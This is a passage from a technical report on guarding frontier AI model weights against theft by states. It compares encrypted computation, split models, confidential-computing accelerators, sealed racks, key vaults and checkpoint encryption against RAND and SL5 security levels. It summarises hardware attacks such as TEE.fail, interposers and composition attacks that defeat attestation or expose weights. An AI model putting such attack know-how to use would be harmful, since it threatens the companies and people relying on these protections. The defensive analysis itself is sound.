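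Computing on encrypted values takes so much computation because each value is part of a very large mathematical object, and each multiplication uses up some of that object's capacity for further work. The software must regularly refresh the encrypted values with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. It must also approximate any step that isn't a simple addition or multiplication.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the fastest results for running a language model on encrypted data. A single pass of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 over 128 encrypted tokens took 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, the same pass needs about 2 × 10¹² operations, which take one H100 about 5 milliseconds at 40 percent of its peak speed. Encryption therefore makes the pass roughly 18,000 times slower on one H100.

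Generating text is slow too. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took just under 100 seconds on a GPU to generate each new token from the same model. In most systems, the user's computer has to take part after every token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) kept the whole process on the server, but each token took 544 seconds on an H100 with GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters.

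Even these figures are for an easier problem than the vault's. In Cachemir the server holds the weights unencrypted, and only the user's prompt is secret from it. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) treats the weights as public. Encrypting the weights would take more computation, because the activations would also be encrypted after the first layer, and multiplying two encrypted numbers is slower than multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one.

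Work on encrypted training is at an earlier stage. *Felid* (2026) fine-tunes existing models, which means training them further, on encrypted data. One of its basic operations multiplies the encrypted data by unencrypted weights. Pre-training takes far more computation than fine-tuning. The idealised Kimi K2 run takes about six weeks on 2,048 H100s, and an 18,000-fold slowdown would stretch that to about 2,000 years.

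The methods are improving fast. On one A100, an older NVIDIA chip, TurboFHE ran a small language model 24.5 times faster than the 2025 system whose algorithm it used. Three more gains of that size would nearly close the gap for inference with readable weights. But much of the 24.5-fold gain came from better software, and nobody knows how often researchers can repeat such a gain.

Secure multiparty computation avoids some of this overhead by splitting each secret number into shares held by different computers. A weight of 7, for example, could be split into 912 on one computer and −905 on another. Each share looks random on its own, but the two add up to the weight. The computers can add shared numbers separately, but to multiply two shared numbers they have to exchange messages or use random values prepared in advance.

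*Federated Inference* (2026) measured a slowdown of 50 to 200 times for small image networks on a laptop, not counting network delay. *FuseFSS* (2026) runs language models this way on two servers with one GPU each, and both servers need fresh key material for every inference. Yu and colleagues object that such methods either send large amounts of data between the computers or depend on an extra party that will not collude with the others.

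Collusion is the main problem on a campus. If both computers are in ordinary halls behind the same guards, an intruder who can reach one can probably reach the other and add the shares together. The company could put one computer in the vault, but in the usual schemes each party works with tables as large as the original weights, so the vault would need at least as many accelerators as the unprotected job. Putting the two sets of machines in separate buildings with separate staff would be considerably safer, but the company would have to secure two large halls and accept a heavy slowdown.

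### Splitting the model so that nobody can assemble it

The last method leaves the weights readable but is meant to stop anyone from collecting a complete, matching set. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues designed it for strangers who train a model together over the internet (*Unextractable Protocol Models*, 2026). Each participant runs one stage of a pipeline. A dishonest participant could leave and rejoin under new names until they had copied every stage.

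To prevent this, the software keeps changing the weights in ways that cancel out, so the model as a whole behaves exactly as before. At the boundary between two stages, it picks a random matrix T, multiplies the last weights of one stage by T, and multiplies the first weights of the next stage by the inverse of T.

Suppose the two weights are single numbers, 6 and 5, whose product is 30. If T is 2 on Monday, they become 12 and 2.5. If T is 4 on Tuesday, they become 24 and 1.25. The product is 30 on both days, but a thief who copies 12 on Monday and 1.25 on Tuesday gets a product of 15.

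A change every 100 steps added only 1.6 percent to training time, and a change every 30 seconds added only about 3 percent to the delay when running a model. Mismatched stages are also of little use to a thief. Long and colleagues found that repairing a model assembled from them took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to train it from scratch. They used small models, some with well under a billion parameters, and simulated the network on one machine.

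The protection assumes that most participants are honest and that an attacker controls only a small fraction p of the machines, which the software assigns to stages at random. If there are R replicas, each with S stages, and the software changes the weights T times (T here is a count), the attacker's chance of getting a matching set is approximately

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

The 3 is there because a participant can align weights from three consecutive periods. With ten replicas of 16 stages and an attacker who controls one machine in a thousand, the chance is negligible even after a million changes.

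A gigawatt campus has far more replicas, which helps the attacker, who needs only one copy of each stage and can take it from any replica. With 1,000 replicas the approximation is no longer accurate, but the exact formula gives the same attacker a 44 percent chance within any three consecutive periods.

An intruder on a campus doesn't have to rely on chance either, because the machines belong to one company, stay in known places and share the same guards and administrators. An intruder who attached a recording device to one copy of each stage would get matching weights, because the devices would all record at the same moment. A device that stayed in place could also record each new T and undo the changes later. An administrator with access to every machine would not need any devices.

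The method could still help in a hardened hall. Because the weights change, an intruder who moved one device from rack to rack could not combine layers copied hours apart. But the method works only where each machine has just part of the model, so it offers no protection in fully sharded training or reinforcement learning, where a thief can get the whole model from one server.

### Which methods fail in principle, and which on cost

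| Method | Are the weights hidden from the accelerators? | Does it support training? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight streaming | No | Yes | 400 GB/s each way per replica |
| Masked inputs | No | Yes | Much faster than using a TEE alone |
| Masked weights | Partly, and attacks have broken several schemes | Inference only so far | About twice the delay in one system |
| Homomorphic encryption | Possible, but current systems for language models hide only the data | Fine-tuning only | About 18,000 times slower |
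| Multiparty computation | Yes, if the parties do not collude | Possible in principle | 50 to 200 times slower on small networks |
| Split models | No, each machine can read its own part | Yes | 1.6 percent more training time |

Weight streaming and masked inputs both give the accelerators readable weights by design, so faster hardware would not make either one secure. Fully random weight masks fail because the trusted side has to do as much work as it sends to the accelerators. Split models fail on a campus because one intruder or administrator can reach every part.

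Homomorphic encryption currently requires too much computation to be practical. In principle, outside accelerators could train a model while its weights stay encrypted, so a large enough improvement in efficiency would make the vault workable. Multiparty computation is closer to practical speeds, but even a faster version would require the company to keep the parties truly separate. Masks with a simple structure add little enough computation to be practical for inference, but nobody has shown that they would protect a frontier model against a state.

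By comparison, protection built into the accelerator slows inference very little. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100's confidential computing mode reduced throughput by 4 to 8 percent. This mode leaves the weights readable inside the chip, so its value here depends on how well the chip resists an attacker with physical access.

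## Can protection built into the chip replace a guarded building?

Protection built into the chip cannot yet replace a guarded building if the thief is a state. Confidential computing can keep the weights from people who control a server's software, including its administrators, and NVIDIA's recent accelerators also encrypt most of the traffic between chips. But the weights remain readable inside the accelerator. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can use equipment costing under $1,000 to defeat the checks that determine which machines receive the decryption key.

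### From power-on to the decryption key

If a vault sends encrypted weights to an ordinary hall, the company needs to know that the receiving machine is genuine and runs the right software before releasing the key. NVIDIA's accelerators establish this in five steps.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each accelerator. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host computer never have access to this key, so a signature made with it identifies one particular chip.
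2. When the accelerator starts, it runs only firmware (its built-in software) that carries NVIDIA's signature. It also takes measurements, which are short fingerprints of the firmware and settings in use.
3. The driver, the program that controls the accelerator, runs inside a TEE on the server's main processor. The driver and the accelerator agree on a temporary secret key and use it to encrypt what they send each other.
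4. In remote attestation, the accelerator signs a report of its measurements. A separate service compares them, along with measurements from the processor's TEE, against known good values.
5. If they match, a server that NVIDIA calls a key broker releases the decryption key into protected memory.

A company could keep the key broker in its vault, which would then control which machines can read the weights.

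Once the machine is running, encryption protects data moving between the processor and the accelerator. The accelerator cannot read the processor's protected memory directly, so the software encrypts the data and leaves it in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the accelerator fetches and decrypts it. The cipher also detects any change to the data, and a counter stops an attacker from recording a valid message and sending it again (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Confidential mode also disables the accelerator's debugging port and blocks the remote maintenance routes that could reach its data.

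These protections are useful even to a company that owns its whole campus, because guards at the door can't stop an administrator with a legitimate login. A state may bribe an insider, and many insiders at a data center are administrators who control machines without needing to read what is on them.

### What each generation encrypts

NVIDIA has released three generations of accelerators with confidential computing: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. It sells Rubin accelerators in racks with its own Vera processors, a combination called Vera Rubin.

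| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server processor's memory | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD processor | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD processor | Vera supports confidential computing |
| Link between processor and accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between accelerators | Not encrypted in the eight-accelerator mode | Encrypted, for up to eight accelerators | Encrypted, for all 72 in a rack |
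| Accelerator memory | Not encrypted | Not encrypted | NVIDIA's documents mention no encryption |

The main change so far is that NVIDIA's Blackwell encrypts NVLink, the links between accelerators. In Hopper servers with eight accelerators, NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted to improve performance, so a device on those links could record intermediate results and, in fully sharded training, the weights.

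Vera Rubin extends the protected area from a server to a rack. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet describes a single trusted execution environment covering 72 accelerators, 36 processors and the links between them. According to Aubrey in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, NVIDIA's earlier Grace processor had no confidential computing, so Vera Rubin is also the first generation in which NVIDIA's own processor can be part of the protected area.

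Rubin does not appear to change how accelerator memory is protected. Aubrey lists encryption for PCIe (the standard connection to other devices), for NVLink, and for the links between processors and accelerators, but not for HBM4, the memory Rubin uses. NVIDIA's article on the Rubin design describes HBM4 at length without mentioning encryption. NVIDIA says on a product page that Rubin "protects" memory, but this could mean only that the hardware blocks other devices from reading it, as earlier generations do.

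NVIDIA leaves this memory unencrypted because it is fast and sits in the same package as the accelerator, where an attacker cannot easily attach a recording device. A Rubin accelerator can read its memory at 22 TB/s, about six times the speed of its NVLink connections. Encryption at that speed would make an intruder's job harder, but the accelerator's cores would still have to multiply unencrypted numbers.

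### What it costs in speed

Confidential computing slows training more than would be expected from the figures for inference. Verma and Drean, who work at Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential computing, published four training tests in June 2026. They fine-tuned existing models on servers with eight accelerators.

| Model and hardware | What the test trained | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
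| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s (Hopper) | Adapters only | 32.3 percent |
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s (Hopper) | The full model | 18.0 percent |
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s (Blackwell) | Adapters only | 29.7 percent |
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s (Blackwell) | The full model | 21.0 percent |

Each figure compares one run that used confidential computing with one that did not. The protected runs also used Intel's memory encryption. Verma and Drean let each run warm up and then took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps. Because there was only one run of each kind, small differences between rows mean little. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in showing that confidential computing barely reduces speed, which makes speed losses this large more believable.

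The delay comes from sending commands and data across encrypted connections, while the arithmetic runs at full speed. On Blackwell, starting one small program on the accelerator took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4, and a training step can involve hundreds or thousands of such programs. Each exchange between accelerators took another 10 to 15 microseconds. Training only adapters involves less arithmetic per step, so these fixed delays take up a larger share of the time.

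None of the tests approaches the scale of a frontier training run. Frontier runs involve more arithmetic per step, which should reduce the percentage lost, but they also split models into more parts, which requires more exchanges between those parts. In an inference test with the large model Kimi K2.6, a server under full load kept 73 percent of its throughput when Verma and Drean split the model four ways, but 68 percent when they split it eight ways. The training tests also ran inside single servers, so they don't show how much protecting traffic among thousands of servers would slow training.

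Confidential computing could slow training runs most when they keep optimizer values outside the accelerators. In the GLM-5.2 run, those values came to about 279 GB per accelerator. On the Blackwell server that Verma and Drean tested, sending that much data from the processor to an accelerator would take 5 seconds without confidential computing and about 19 seconds with it.

If training slowed by 21 percent, as it did for the full Llama model, a gigawatt campus with six equal halls would lose more than one hall's worth of computing. Idealised pre-training for Kimi K2 would take about seven and a half weeks instead of six. A company would have to weigh this lost computing against the cost of guards and walls.

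NVIDIA's own figures are much lower, but they cover inference. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent when NVIDIA ran Qwen 3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, on eight Blackwell accelerators. NVIDIA had adapted the software for confidential computing, which makes a large difference. Verma and Drean found that confidential computing lengthened the delay between tokens by as little as 1 percent with adapted software, but more than doubled it with unadapted software and few users.

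The performance lost in training will probably shrink, but physical security is a harder problem. Tinfoil and NVIDIA both expect better performance from hardware that encrypts data directly on the connection, which removes the bounce buffer. Aubrey's description of Vera Rubin includes this feature.

### What an attacker at the rack can do

Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats that NVIDIA's confidential computing does not cover. They do promise protection against basic physical attacks, such as interposers, devices that sit on a connection and record what passes through. They say that interposers on PCIe or on a server's ordinary memory should not be able to leak data. But Hopper and Blackwell rely on Intel and AMD processors to encrypt ordinary memory, and SecurityWeek reports that both companies consider attacks that require physical access out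 of scope. NVIDIA's promise about ordinary memory therefore depends on processors whose makers do not promise the same protection.

Researchers tested this weak point in 2025 with three attacks on the TEEs in server processors. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which followed within weeks, works on the newer DDR5 and defeats the latest protections from Intel and AMD. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reports that the equipment for it costs under $1,000. The researchers used the attack to extract secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. Intel and AMD published advisories but repeated that they do not design against physical attacks.

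Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes and that the attacker must also have compromised the core of the server's operating system. The second condition offers little protection, because a TEE is meant to keep data secret even from someone who controls the operating system.

TEE.fail showed that someone with a stolen attestation key could run AI work outside any TEE and still pass NVIDIA's checks. A vault that trusted those checks could send its decryption key to an unprotected machine, so a thief may not need to read the accelerator's memory, which TEE.fail does not do. The company could also check each machine against its own inventory, but that would not help if the thief had taken the attestation key from a machine on the list.

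Vera Rubin racks may be less exposed, because Vera uses different memory from the DDR5 that TEE.fail targets. But Vera's memory also comes in replaceable modules outside the processor, so the company would need to test whether a similar attack works. NVIDIA also sells an eight-accelerator Rubin server with x86 processors, the kind that Intel and AMD make.

The accelerator's signing key is another risk because, unlike the weights in memory, it survives when the power is off. A state could spend months in a laboratory trying to extract the key from a discarded or stolen accelerator. If it succeeded, it might be able to make another machine pass for that accelerator. The company can remove every missing or retired chip from its list of trusted machines, but this would not help if the state had extracted the key before the chip was delivered.

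Some weaknesses can be exploited without such work on the chip. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by studying patterns in encrypted data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 independent review of NVIDIA's system, found that the encryption covers most of the data but not always the information around it. Some messages between the driver and the accelerator, for example, have encrypted contents but readable labels. The review also notes that NVIDIA's proprietary components make the system hard for outsiders to analyse, so a company that relies on the chip has to take some of its security on trust.

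### The chip that the SL5 draft asks for

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the server, taps the cables, or physically attacks the hardware. Data would arrive encrypted. Only the accelerator would decrypt it, and it would encrypt everything it sent out. Blackwell has some of the features they ask for.

| Feature in the draft | Blackwell |
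|---|---|
| Built-in identity, key storage and attestation | Has a fused signing key and supports attestation |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes, for up to eight |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator itself controls | Depends on a TEE in the server's processor |
| Checks that only authorised, signed code runs | Depend on a TEE in the server's processor |
| Tamper protection for the cores and accelerator memory | Outside the vendor's threat model |
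| Defence against combining permitted operations | None |

The accelerator relies on the processor to control its memory and check its code, which matters because of TEE.fail. An accelerator that did both itself would be much less exposed if an attacker broke the processor's TEE.

The last row concerns what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks. Suppose the company has approved one program that copies data within the accelerator and another that sends out finished results. Each is harmless in normal use, but an attacker who controls the server might run the first to copy the weights into the results area and then run the second to send them out. Checking signatures would not stop this, because both programs are genuine.

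Thiergart and colleagues consider two remedies promising. With Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the owner no longer has to trust the server's processor. The accelerator isolates its own memory, and its firmware checks each task and the order of the tasks, so an attacker could not run approved programs in an unapproved order. NVIDIA or another chip maker would have to build these protections into its products.

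The other remedy uses fused kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on an accelerator, and fusing several into one larger program leaves an attacker fewer steps to rearrange. The company would allow only fused kernels that it had verified could not leak data, alone or in combination. It could do this without the chip maker's help, but its engineers would have to write and verify the kernels, and researchers change their training code often.

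Both remedies protect against an attacker who controls the server's software, but not against one who opens the package and reads a running chip. To stop that attack, the draft requires tamper protection on the chip's cores and memory, which is the requirement furthest from what vendors now offer. RAND's experts still gave a top-priority state operation about an even chance of defeating good tamper protection.

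Timing is a problem too. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, and that companies must approach chip makers while a design is still open to change. Their draft also puts the accelerators in shielded racks inside a hardened building, so it doesn't rely on the chip alone.

### Sealing the server or the rack

A company that cannot buy a tamper-resistant accelerator could put ordinary accelerators inside an enclosure that detects tampering. Banks protect their most important cryptographic keys this way, in small sealed computers called hardware security modules. In many designs, a fine mesh of conducting tracks surrounds the electronics. If someone drills or cuts through the mesh, a circuit detects the break and erases the keys. Thiergart and colleagues already require the encryption devices on links between SL5 sites to meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3,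 a US government standard. At that level, a device must respond when someone opens its cover.

An enclosure around a rack could respond to tampering by cutting the power, which would clear the accelerators' memory. Resetting an accelerator also destroys the temporary keys that protect its traffic, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The enclosure would block the kind of device used in TEE.fail, because an intruder would have to open the enclosure to reach the server's memory.

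A rack is much harder to seal than a small module, because power cables, network cables and cooling pipes have to pass through the enclosure and technicians need to get in. Aubrey describes racks whose parts technicians can replace while the rest of the rack keeps working, which is meant to avoid interrupting long training runs. With a sealed rack, they would have to clear the weights before opening it, then inspect the hardware, reseal the rack and repeat attestation.

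If each of the roughly 3,200 to 5,600 Rubin racks on a gigawatt campus had one false alarm a year, the campus would have 9 to 15 a day. Each would remove 72 accelerators from a training run without warning. Training methods that can continue after losing some machines, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, would limit the damage, but the company would still need enough vetted technicians to inspect every rack that shut down.

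Smaller enclosures would make each alarm less disruptive. Each computing tray in a Rubin rack holds four accelerators, two processors and their memory. Sealing each tray would protect every place where its weights are readable, if the hardware encrypted everything leaving the tray. Vera Rubin already encrypts the links between accelerators, but the company would also have to encrypt traffic to other racks and to storage. The drawback is that a gigawatt campus would need between 58,000 and 100,000 enclosures.

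Sealed trays would still need guards, because a state with enough time could practise on identical trays and find a way through the mesh. But an intruder may need only three unsupervised minutes to compromise an ordinary server. If getting into a sealed tray took several hours, regular patrols and inspections might catch the intruder before the weights were exposed.

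## What can a small vault guard during a training run?

A small vault can guard the keys to a training run and any models that nobody is using. It can also store checkpoints, but it must send out the whole training state whenever the run restarts from one. The weights in the accelerators always stay outside the vault, so it mainly reduces the number of other copies a thief could take.

### Keys

A hardware security module, the small sealed computer that banks use, protects a cryptographic key by keeping it inside and using it only there. Another computer sends the module a document to sign or data to decrypt, and the module returns only the result. An attacker who takes over that other computer can misuse the key while the module is switched on, but cannot copy it.

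The company also has to guard against its own staff. Under two-person release, the module does nothing until at least two authorised people act together. Split knowledge divides a key so that nobody knows all of it. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The company picks a line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line and find 7, but one person can't, because many lines pass through a single point. Real schemes use much larger numbers, and curves that take more points to reconstruct.

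The best public example of such a vault protects the root key of the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged the answer, and the root key is at the top of this chain of signatures. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the system, keeps the key in two duplicate facilities in Culpeper, Virginia, and Los Angeles, both inside commercial data centers that belong to Equinix. ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report* describes seven tiers of physical security. Equinix controls the outer two, ICANN controls the next three, and the innermost two are safes and the locked boxes inside them.

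The modules stay switched off in the safes except during ceremonies, which happen about four times a year. Each ceremony takes three to eight hours and at least a dozen people (ICANN, *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies*, 2023). Some know safe combinations, and others control the smart cards that activate a module. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, requires cards from three of seven outside officers (*Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy*, 2025). Every card has the PIN 11223344, which is printed in the policy, so the protection comes from controlling the cards. Another key encrypts the backups. Seven other people hold shares of that key, and any five can rebuild it.

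The surrounding building can be fairly ordinary. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) requires at least 10 meters between the key and any unmonitored public area, but it requires only office-level cooling and relies on the host's guards to respond to alarms. IANA (2026) reports that the root key system has passed sixteen consecutive audits without an exception. These audits check whether ICANN's controls work as intended, and the published 2023 report excludes Equinix's controls, so the record doesn't show that the rooms would stop a state.

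This arrangement works because the root key is tiny, rarely used and never leaves its modules in readable form, though IANA allows encrypted copies for backup and transport between the two sites. The key seldom changes. A timeline from NOG.FI, a group of Finnish network operators, lists one replacement in 2018 and the next in October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the 2026 replacement went as planned. Weights in training meet none of these conditions.

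| | Root key | Weights in training | Key to a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 256 bytes | 2 TB for a trillion parameters | 32 bytes |
| Use | About four times a year | At least twice per step | At every restart from storage |
| Changes | Twice so far | Every step | With every checkpoint |
| Leaves the vault in readable form | No | Yes, to every training hall | Usually |
| After a theft | ICANN can replace it | Nothing gets the model back | The thief can open that checkpoint |

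A checkpoint key is as easy to store as the root key but harder to use safely. The root key produces signatures, which ICANN publishes, whereas a checkpoint key produces readable weights. Either the module has to decrypt terabytes of data itself, which would be slow, or the key has to go to the accelerators. A common solution is to keep a master key in the module and use it to encrypt many working keys, one for each piece of each checkpoint, so that a thief who captures a working key can open only that piece. Once an accelerator has passed attestation, the module decrypts the working key for its piece and sends it over an encrypted connection.

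People can't approve every release of a working key, because a large training run can fail several times an hour. Human approval can be much slower than that. IANA's policy allows 30 days' notice for a DNS root key ceremony, and the pandemic delayed the second replacement of that key because ICANN's outside representatives could not travel. The company would have to release working keys automatically and reserve two-person approval for rarer decisions, such as adding machines to the trusted list or taking a model off the campus.

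### Checkpoints

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) says existing security standards don't cover checkpoints well enough and recommends strong access controls wherever companies store them.

Engineers decide how often to save by balancing two costs. If each save stops training for a time δ, the run saves at intervals of T, and failures come on average M apart, the share of time lost is about

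δ/T + T/(2M)

Here δ/T is the share of time spent saving, and T/(2M) is the share lost to failures, each of which wipes out half an interval of work on average. The total is smallest when T = √(2δM), so a run that fails more often should save more often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a run on 504 GPUs that failed every 56.2 hours on average and, in one phase, saved every 2.2 hours. By the formula, the run would lose about 2 percent of its time in that phase to repeated work.

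Larger clusters fail far more often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total if each server has eight GPUs. With 100,000 GPUs they expect a failure every 18 minutes, much more often than if failures rose in proportion to the number of GPUs. At that rate, a run using all 230,000 to 400,000 accelerators on a gigawatt campus would have a failure every five to eight minutes. Meta saves the training state to remote storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, likewise give 30 minutes or 100 steps as typical intervals.

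Suppose a one-trillion-parameter model saves its checkpoints to the vault every 30 minutes. Each checkpoint takes up 14 TB, which is the full training state without the gradients. The average traffic into the vault is

14 TB × 8 bits per byte / 1,800 s = 62 Gb/s

To reload the checkpoint in ten minutes, the vault has to send out

14 TB × 8 bits per byte / 600 s = 187 Gb/s

Traffic into the vault is mainly an engineering problem. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that the storage network can become a bottleneck when GPUs save checkpoints, because it is often slower than the training network. Data entering the vault doesn't help a thief take anything out, though, and the company could use a link that physically carries data only inward.

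The outward traffic is a security problem because restarting the run requires a fast link, which a thief could also use to steal the model. The weights are a seventh of the checkpoint's size, so a thief could copy them out in a seventh of the time it takes to restart the run.

| Outbound cap on the vault | Time to reload the checkpoint | Time to steal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 187 Gb/s | 10 minutes | 86 seconds |
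| 10 Gb/s | 3 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 31 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 3.5 years | 6 months |

A vault therefore cannot restart a run quickly if there is a tight cap on the data it sends to the cluster. The company could instead put a tight cap between the training halls and the outside world, but then it would have to protect the halls too.

A training run could also avoid reloading from the vault after each failure. With saves 33 minutes apart and random failures every 18 minutes on average, a run that reloaded every time would reach its next save only about one time in six. Salpekar and colleagues therefore divide the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas. When one fails, the others keep training, and the failed replica later copies the current training state from a healthy one. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised productive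 time from 44 to 80 percent. Only a restart of the whole system uses remote storage.

Wan and colleagues avoid remote storage by saving checkpoints at every step to ordinary memory and solid-state drives in the training servers, with backups on other servers. This adds less than 0.9 percent to training time. *TierCheck* (2026) similarly uses two tiers of checkpoints for quick recovery and a third tier in case a whole rack fails.

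A vault could serve as the last tier and receive one checkpoint a day, which would need only 1.3 Gb/s inbound. If a disaster destroyed everything in the halls, the company would lose up to a day of training. Guards could carry the vault's drives to a new cluster, so the vault could do without an outbound connection. However, the recent checkpoints would be on drives in the halls, where a thief could take them.

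### Encrypting checkpoints on the accelerators

The company can reduce that risk by having each accelerator encrypt its share of the checkpoint with a new working key before sending it anywhere. The accelerator then encrypts the working key with a public key from the vault and erases the unencrypted copy of the working key. Only the module in the vault has the private key needed to decrypt the working key, so accelerators can save checkpoints without holding any lasting secret.

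Encryption should add little delay. Only one replica has to save the weights and optimizer values, because the others have identical copies. If that replica spans 256 accelerators, each has about 55 GB to encrypt. On the Blackwell server that Verma and Drean tested, encrypted transfers to an accelerator ran at about 15 GB/s. At that speed, each share would take about four seconds, and training could continue during part of that time.

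The bulk storage then needs less guarding, because a thief who takes a drive gets only encrypted data. For a restart, the vault sends out 256 working keys, about 8 kilobytes in total, instead of 14 TB. This allows a very tight outbound cap, but the cap no longer protects much because a thief needs only the same 8 kilobytes. The vault has to limit how many keys it releases and which machines receive them. Attestation is therefore critical, because a thief with a copy of the encrypted checkpoint could request the keys by impersonating a trusted accelerator, which TEE.fail made possible.

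Encryption doesn't stop someone from deleting checkpoints, so the company still needs a second copy elsewhere. Encryption can detect changes to the data, which helps against the checkpoint tampering that the Foundation for American Innovation describes. An attacker could still substitute an older, valid checkpoint unless the vault records which one is latest.

In Meta's system for peer-to-peer recovery, a healthy GPU writes its state to ordinary memory, and the recovering GPU fetches it over the network. The company would have to encrypt that copy too.

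### Finished and retired models

The vault is most useful for models that nobody is running. A finished model doesn't change, so the company can copy it to a drive once, check the copy and disconnect the drive. The weights are still billions of times larger than the root key, but at 2 TB they fit on a single drive, which can sit in a safe as ICANN's modules do. No network attack can reach a disconnected drive, and a thief would have to get through the vault's doors and guards. The company should also encrypt the drive and keep the key elsewhere, so that a thief would need both to read the weights.

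ICANN's procedures would work well for drives that hold model weights. Staff could seal each drive in a numbered, tamper-evident bag, keep copies at two sites, and open a safe only with several people present. If someone opens a bag without permission, ICANN can treat the key as compromised and replace it. A company cannot undo the theft of a model that way, so it depends more on guards to stop the intruder in time.

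Training also produces many earlier versions of a model, and these belong in the vault. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes saving the weights alone, at an eighth of the size of a full checkpoint, so that engineers can return to an earlier version if training goes wrong. In its example, the weights are saved every 1,000 steps. At that interval, K2-Horizon's 450,000 steps of pre-training would leave 450 saved models, and a thief would value the later ones almost as much as the finished model.

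Offline custody does little to prevent theft while live copies exist elsewhere. Suppose a state has a 50 percent chance of stealing a model from the halls and a separate 10 percent chance of stealing it from storage. Its chance of getting the model at least one way is

1 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 55 percent

If better security cuts the chance of theft from the vault to 0.1 percent while the halls also hold a copy of the model, the total chance of theft falls only to about 50 percent. Once the company has removed the model from the halls, the same improvement cuts the total from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. These percentages are illustrative, but the vault always matters most when it holds the only copy. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has released it to the public.

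While the model is running, an offline copy still lets the company restore clean weights if sabotage destroys the halls or someone alters the live weights.

When the company retires a model, it gets the full benefit only if it erases every other copy, including those on servers' local drives and on machines that generated attempts for reinforcement learning. Encryption makes this easier, because destroying a key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, even copies the company has forgotten. IANA has a similar rule for old root keys, which staff must destroy at the next ceremony after a 30-day waiting period. But copies that somebody saved unencrypted stay readable, so the company still has to search for those.

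## Where do published security standards draw the physical boundary?

RAND's 2024 study and the SL5 Task Force's draft standard give the most detailed public guidance on protecting weights from a state. They put the training accelerators and much else inside the hardened area, and neither describes a small vault beside ordinary halls. Other 2026 publications on AI data centers do not yet set a physical boundary.

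The way to compare these documents is to ask which rooms have to withstand a state.

### RAND's security levels

RAND lists security measures for each of its five levels, and each level includes everything in the levels below it. It offers the lists as benchmarks for security teams and warns against treating them as a standard. These are the measures that bear most on the boundary:

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
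|---|---|---|---|
| Where weights may be | A few centrally managed locations | "Protected setups", physically separate from the outside world | A completely isolated network, or special sealed devices inside an SL4 setup |
| Limit on data leaving | On some ways of using the weights | On every network connection, for example 5 percent of the weights' size per year | Also 50 GB a month from the isolated network, by any route |
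| Weights in use | Only through software that makes copying hard | Confidential computing, when available | In the isolated network or the sealed devices |
| Getting in | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space | Guards and electronic systems on every route; no person or pair can enter without further approval | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works alone |
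| Looking for devices | Sweeps about once a month | No phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the setup | Close inspection of every machine about once a week |

A well-run commercial data center could meet SL3's physical requirements. SL4 is the first level meant to defend against states. RAND lets a company have several protected setups, each as small as a single device or as large as a whole data center, so a vault would formally qualify.

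The outbound cap rules it out for training. For a one-trillion-parameter model, whose weights take up 2 TB, RAND's example allows

0.05 × 2 TB = 100 GB per year, or about 25 kb/s

At that rate, a 14 TB checkpoint would take 140 years to leave the vault. RAND also advises companies to base such limits on an "effective" size at least ten times smaller than the real one, because a thief might copy only 4 bits of each weight or only part of a mixture-of-experts model. With a limit ten times lower, the full checkpoint would take 1,400 years. RAND says the 5 percent figure needs more research, but no plausible correction would let a vault supply a training cluster, so the accelerators have to be inside the protected setup.

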